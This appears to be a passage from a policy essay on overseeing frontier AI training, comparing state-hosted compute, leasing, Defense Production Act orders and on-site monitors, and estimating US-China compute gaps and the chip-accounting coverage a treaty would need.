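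The legal basis for stationing monitors in a data center is stronger than for seizing it, but incomplete. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs, which is a precedent for demanding information but not for keeping monitors on site. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. It made an exception for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as liquor and firearms, but AI has no such history. The safest course would be for Congress to make admitting monitors a condition of a license to operate a large cluster.

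| Route | Cost | Speed | Legal basis | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build state sites | About $94 billion in chips to match five developers' research and training in late 2025 | About 18 months to two years per building | Ordinary spending, if Congress provides the money | Only what the state builds, and a shrinking share if private growth continues |
| Lease private halls | About $390 million for the example run, mostly recoverable from the developer | Months | Contract | Good for developers that rent, poor for those that own |
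| Compel companies under the Defense Production Act | Contract prices, plus litigation | Weeks to issue an order, longer if a court blocks it | Disputed beyond defense needs | Potentially most domestic compute |
| Station monitors at private sites | Perhaps $500 million a year in staff, plus equipment | Months once a law passes | Probably a new statute | Every site the law names and the authorities can find |

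Leasing is underrated because it gives the state real custody of a training run without waiting for new construction. A government could try hosting with one data center hall and one willing developer. But only monitoring can plausibly reach most frontier compute within a couple of years, at a small fraction of the cost of hosting.

### Where the training would go

Suppose a government built Solstice and offered it for supervised frontier training, but didn't restrict private sites. A developer using Solstice would have to accept stricter security, a queue and officials who could halt the run. Abilene has room for ten runs the size of the example, without those conditions. Some developers might still choose the state site because it protected them against theft or because the chips were cheap. But the developers most worried about what an inspector might find would stay away, so the state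 would supervise the runs that least needed it.

A rule for all domestic sites would close that gap but would not cover sites abroad. Epoch AI notes that American cloud companies commonly build data centers abroad and that Chinese companies can rent compute outside China. Its list of large sites includes two in Malaysia. A developer facing a strict rule at home could move a training run abroad without moving its headquarters or most of its staff.

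This would be worse than an unsupervised run in Texas because American inspectors would need another government's permission to enter, and the site might be harder to defend. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries that want to harm their rivals. Domestic sites face that danger too, but the United States can station guards and air defenses around a site in Ohio much more easily than around one in Johor. A rule meant to make frontier training safer could therefore push it to places where sabotage or theft is easier.

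The rule therefore has to apply to developers as well as buildings. Congress could require American companies to train above the threshold only at monitored sites, in any country. For foreign companies, the United States could make monitoring a condition of exporting the chips, which gives it some influence as long as the best chips are American designs. Neither measure would cover a foreign developer using foreign chips, so that case would require a treaty.

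### China's smaller sites

China's participation matters most to such a treaty, and its largest sites hold far less compute than the largest American ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other leading Chinese sites reviewed in the paper were likely to match or slightly exceed it.

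An earlier estimate put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2, but with Epoch AI's newer figure for Colossus 2, the share is about 5.5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, so the site is growing much more slowly than the record for compute at a single American site.

China's compute is limited by its supply of good chips, not by electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of Chinese data centers of all kinds, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also less efficient. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. A treaty that limited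 sites by megawatts would therefore let the United States keep about two and a half times as much compute per site as China.

A limit on computing speed looks fairer but has the opposite effect. Koopmanschap and Barten list such limits alongside the caps on training compute. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and Aguirre would prohibit speeds above 10²⁰, which is about 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit peak. If Aguirre's limit applied to a whole site, Horinger would have to switch off 38% of its compute and Colossus 2 would have to switch off 97%. (Solstice would exceed the limit about sixteenfold, so a government that signed up to this could not host frontier training on it either.)

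A cap on the size of training runs would also be lopsided, because it would forbid something that American companies can do much faster than China. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in eight days, while Horinger, one of China's best sites, would need 144. Freezing both countries at their current number of chips would instead favor the United States by making its lead permanent. There may be no neutral formula, so negotiators would probably have to trade. For example, China could accept a freeze in exchange for access to American models.

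The difference in scale also affects verification. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, which comes to about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. If the companies' declarations understated this by 1%, the missing 143,000 would exceed everything running at Horinger, one of China's biggest data centers. American officials might see the gap as a clerical error, but Chinese officials would see enough compute for a large secret project.

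China's smuggled chips would be awkward to declare. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, on top of the 1.12 million it attributes to China without them. Beijing would have to admit how many there are, and their serial numbers would help American investigators work out who had sold them. A treaty would probably need an amnesty covering these chips.

### What share has to be covered

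For a license that requires training at a state site, the share depends on how much of a developer's work the license covers. Suppose it covers only the main training runs, and the five leading developers each do two a year at the size of Grok 4, or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization, one H100 does about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so the ten runs need:

(10 × 5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (1.25 × 10²²) ≈ 400,000 H100-equivalents, working all year

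| What the state would host | H100-equivalents | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs a year at the size of Grok 4 | 400,000 | 2% |
| All research and training by five developers | About 3 million | 15% |
| Everything those developers do, including serving users | About 6.1 million | 30% |

Two percent is surprisingly little, and Solstice could supply it if the scientists gave up about half the machine. But the amount of compute needed will grow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the largest training runs grow by a factor of four to five each year, so ten such runs would need 1.6 to 2 million H100-equivalents a year later. The total stock of chips is growing too, but a host would have to expand as fast as the industry just to keep its share.

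The 2% also excludes most of what developers do with their research compute. Epoch AI found that experiments, rather than final training runs, used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A developer could do much of its reinforcement learning and nearly all of its testing of new methods outside the state's facilities. If the regulator wants to oversee that work too, the state needs to host closer to 15%, and monitors at private sites start to look much more practical.

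Whatever share of compute the state hosts, the license has to apply to every other cluster large enough for a prohibited run. Otherwise developers could choose whether to train on the state-hosted 2% or elsewhere without a license.

A treaty needs a much higher share, though monitors can supply nearly all of it. What matters is how many chips are left uncovered and whether a violator could combine enough of them. Let M be the number of H100s needed to break the limit in nine months, S the total stock, and k the largest fraction of the uncovered chips that any one violator could bring together. Then:

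Coverage needed = 1 − M ÷ (k × S)

For private violators, k should be fairly small, because the missing chips belong to many unrelated owners. With k at 5%, which is only a guess, the results are:

| Ban above | H100s needed (M) | Coverage needed if k = 5% | Coverage needed if k = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 43,000 | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 430 | 99.96% | 99.998% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 43 | 99.996% | 99.9998% |

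Koopmanschap and Barten guess that investigators would fail to account for about a million chips, which corresponds to 95% coverage. That is nearly enough for the highest cap but far too little for the other two, unless investigators do much better than public records suggest. Training across many sites makes the problem worse because it raises k.

A cheating government can pool its missing chips, so for a treaty between states the last column is the safer guide. Each country also has to meet the standard separately. Accounting for 95% of compute worldwide would leave about a million H100-equivalents missing, nearly as much as all the compute Epoch AI attributes to China. To rule out 43,000 hidden chips on each side, inspectors would have to account for about 96% of China's 1.12 million and 99.7% of what the five American companies own.

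Solstice would supply about 4% of the world total. Monitors in company-owned buildings would have to cover nearly all the rest.
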